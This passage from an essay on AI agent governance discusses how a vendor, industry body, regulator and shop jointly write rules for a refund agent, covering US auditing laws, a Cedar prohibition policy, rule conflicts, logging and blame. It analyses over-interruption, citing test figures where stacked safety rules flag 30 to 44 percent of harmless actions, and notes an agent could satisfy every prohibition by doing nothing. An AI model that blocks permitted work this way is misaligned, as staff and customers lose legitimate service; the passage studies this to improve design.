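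Recent American laws and bills mostly deal with private firms that check compliance rather than firms that write rules. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two of them on September 9, 2026. One sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The other requires a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from that date. These audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

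The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported in July that Illinois had the only American AI law requiring an outside audit. A draft federal bill would require the largest model developers to hire verification organisations licensed by the government. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of a similar licensing scheme, due by November 1, 2026. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require a state office to review its regulations for outside verifiers every year.

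These measures could give a regulator more people to check compliance, but somebody else would still have to write the shop's rules.

### Which rule wins

When several authors write rules for one agent, some of the rules will conflict. The simplest solution is to let every author tighten the rules and none loosen them. If A₁ to A₄ are the sets of actions that the four authors would each permit, the agent may do only what all four permit:

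A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ∩ A₄

If the vendor permits refunds up to $500, the association up to $250 and the shop up to $100, the limit is $100. The order in which they write their rules doesn't matter, and a later author can't permit anything an earlier one has forbidden.

In Cedar, a prohibition overrides any permission, but permissions work the other way, because a single one is enough to allow a request that nobody has forbidden. The shop's earlier Cedar policy permits refunds up to $100. If a vendor's rule pack added a permission for refunds up to $500, the agent could pay $300 without the shop's agreement. To prevent this, the shop has to write its limit as a prohibition:

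```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"the-shops-gateway"
) when {
  context.input.amount > 100
};
```

The gateway now denies a $300 refund no matter who permits it. Authors who share a Cedar rule set could avoid the problem by agreeing that only the operator writes permissions and everyone else writes prohibitions.

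Letting each author tighten the rules but not loosen them works for prohibitions but not always for duties. An agent can obey every prohibition by doing nothing, but it may then miss a legal deadline for paying a refund. Duties can also conflict, as in the Australian meat-packing plants Braithwaite describes, where health officials wanted the floors washed regularly and safety officials wanted them dry because workers carried sharp tools. He would have let each plant propose its own washing rules after consulting its workers.

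Some prohibitions also need exceptions. In Cedar, a prohibition always overrides a permission, so any exception has to be written into the prohibition, and the prohibition's author must agree to it. Joshi and colleagues criticise this fixed order and propose a language in which a named permission can outrank a named prohibition. In their example, a company forbids agents to export regulated data but lets an agent do so if it presents an approval signed by the compliance authority named in the policy. The ranking is also a rule, so a higher authority can control who changes it. They have not yet developed a protocol that would let a junior author add to a senior author's rules without overriding them.

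Each rule therefore needs a label that tells later authors what they may do with it.

| Kind of rule | What a later author may do | What the rule has to state |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Tighten it | Who wrote it |
| Default | Tighten or loosen it | Who may loosen it |
| Parameter | Choose a value within the permitted range | Who chooses, and what applies until they do |

When a default has no stated owner, responsibility for it can change without anyone noticing. Anthropic offers a command that drafts a description of the user's environment for Claude Code's classifier. If the user accepts the draft, Claude Code saves a complete list without the marker that brings in later changes from Anthropic. The user then has to keep the list up to date, and may not realise it.

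### The refund agent's complete rules

The shop's rules might look like this if a regulator and a retailers' association had each done their part.

| Line | Rule | Author | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send every refund through a gateway that alone holds the login for the payment service | Industry body | Floor |
| 2 | Refund only the card or account that paid | Regulator | Floor |
| 3 | If the agent refuses a refund, pass the case to a person when the customer asks | Regulator | Floor |
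| 4 | Never disclose a gift recipient's address | Regulator | Floor |
| 5 | Hold any refund above [$100] until [the finance manager or deputy] approves it | Industry body for the wording, shop for the values | Parameter |
| 6 | Refuse a second refund on the same order | Vendor | Default that the shop may loosen |
| 7 | Refund only within 30 days of delivery | Shop | Default that the shop may loosen |
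| 8 | Send email only to the customer on the order | Vendor | Default that the shop may loosen |
| 9 | Block messages that match known attacks | Vendor | Default that the shop may loosen |
| 10 | Block the refund if a check fails to return an answer | Vendor | Floor |
| 11 | Record every decision, with the rule's author and version | Industry body | Floor |

Suppose a customer asks for a $140 refund on a faulty coffee machine, paid to a new card. Line 5 holds the refund, and the finance manager approves it. The gateway still blocks it under line 2, because the approval satisfies only line 5.

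Lines 3 and 8 conflict. When a refused customer asks for a person, the agent has to email the case to the shop's complaints desk. Line 8 blocks the email because the desk is not the customer on the order. If prohibitions always take precedence, the shop breaks the law. The regulator couldn't have foreseen the conflict without knowing that this shop's agent hands over cases by email, and the vendor didn't know the desk's address.

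The shop can resolve the conflict because it is allowed to loosen line 8. It adds the complaints desk as a permitted recipient, and the log records the exception under the shop's name. If line 8 had been a floor, the shop would have had to wait for the vendor to change it or find another way to hand over the case.

### How false alarms add up

Each of these rules may be reasonable by itself and still contribute to an agent that is too slow to use. Suppose n rules each wrongly flag a share p of harmless actions, and their errors are independent. A harmless action goes ahead only if none of the n rules flags it, so the share interrupted is

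1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Beno's test of 23 rules with short definitions, Jev 1.14 had a false-positive rate of 2.49% per rule. If errors were independent across rules, at least one rule would flag about 44% of harmless actions (1 − 0.9751²³). Beno observed 30.6%, or 77 of 252 harmless actions.

The figure was lower partly because errors overlap. An action that looks suspicious under one rule may also look suspicious under another, but two false alarms interrupt it only once. The two percentages also cover different actions, since the 2.49% includes dangerous actions that broke one rule and wrongly set off another, whereas the 30.6% covers only harmless actions. With Beno's fuller rules, which included examples and counterexamples, Jev's false-positive rate was 0.83%. For that rate, the formula gives 17%, but Jev interrupted only 4.8% of the harmless actions.

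The false-positive rate per rule can therefore be a poor guide to the total number of interruptions. With the same fuller rules, another model, d1-ultra, had a false-positive rate of 0.23%, less than a third of Jev's. Yet it interrupted 15 of the 252 harmless actions, while Jev interrupted 12. Beno advises builders to measure interruptions per action instead of false positives per rule.

An author who tests only its own rules can't make that measurement. Suppose the four authors divide 23 rules among themselves, each rule has a false-positive rate of 2.49%, and the rules err independently.

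| Author | Number of rules | Harmless actions interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 12 | 26% |
| Industry body | 5 | 12% |
| Regulator | 3 | 7% |
| Shop | 3 | 7% |
| All four together | 23 | 44% |

The vendor would expect to interrupt about a quarter of harmless actions, and the regulator might consider its 7% acceptable for protecting strangers. Only someone who runs all the rules together would find that they interrupt nearly half of harmless actions.

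The operator should be responsible for this total, because every rule runs on its agent, and its staff and customers wait for the decisions. Kaptein and colleagues recommend evaluating rules across all of an organisation's agents together, and warn that a fleet of agents can generate more approval requests than people can meaningfully review. If the shop's agent takes 200 harmless actions a day and the rules interrupt 30.6% of them, staff have about 61 to review. At three minutes each, that takes about three hours, compared with half an hour if the rules interrupt 4.8%.

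The shop could also limit the share of harmless actions that the rules interrupt. To keep the total at 5% with 23 independent rules, each rule could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 450. The shop can't impose this limit on a regulator, but it can send each author the false alarms their rules caused and ask for better wording. It can also loosen defaults, but an auditor should see which ones it loosened and how many interruptions it avoided. A small shop could have the gateway's vendor count the false alarms and still make the decisions itself.

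### Whether everyone can deny blame

After a bad refund, the vendor could blame the shop's limit, the shop could blame the vendor's template, and both could point out that a regulator had approved the arrangement. Critics of shared authorship have good reason to worry about this. An American drug executive told Braithwaite that the company had settled disagreements over a product's safety by asking the Food and Drug Administration, and said "sometimes we get out of making our own decision". Braithwaite hoped companies would take more responsibility for rules they had written themselves.

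Responsibility can also disappear gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms that keep relaxing an agent's approval requirements until a cautious pilot project has the powers of a high-risk system. They quote one summary of the result: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". If the refund threshold is a parameter with a named owner, that person has to sign off on each increase. Approvers should also state what they have approved. DISA's *Vendor STIG Intent Form* (2026), for example, warns that a guide does not mean the military has approved the product, and leaves that decision to the official responsible for each system.

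With named owners and a log, an investigator can assign responsibility for most failures. Suppose the shop's agent pays $5,000 to a fraudster.

| What the investigator finds | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The shop had set the limit at $10,000 | Shop |
| The finance manager approved the refund | Shop |
| The vendor's template confused dollars with cents | Vendor |
| The agent reached the payment service without passing the gateway | Whoever connected the agent to the payment service |
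| No rule covered the refund | Shop, unless another author had agreed to write one |

The log has to contain enough detail to distinguish these cases. Joshi and colleagues' prototype records which rule matched, which version of the policy was in force and who issued any approval. But it records only the names of the fields it checked, not their values, so a reader could tell that a rule had checked the amount but not that the amount was $5,000. It also doesn't make tampering evident. The shop would need to record the values and keep a copy of the log that neither the shop nor the vendor could alter.

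The table divides responsibility only among the authors. A customer should be able to make a claim against the shop without finding out who wrote line 5. Having a single author wouldn't guarantee accountability either, as Air Canada showed when it tried to blame its own chatbot.

The last row is the hardest, because a rule that doesn't exist has no author in the log. When the law requires a company to write a rule, Braithwaite suggests punishing a missing rule more severely than a broken one. For other missing rules, the shop is the natural choice, because it decided which payments the agent could make without a person.
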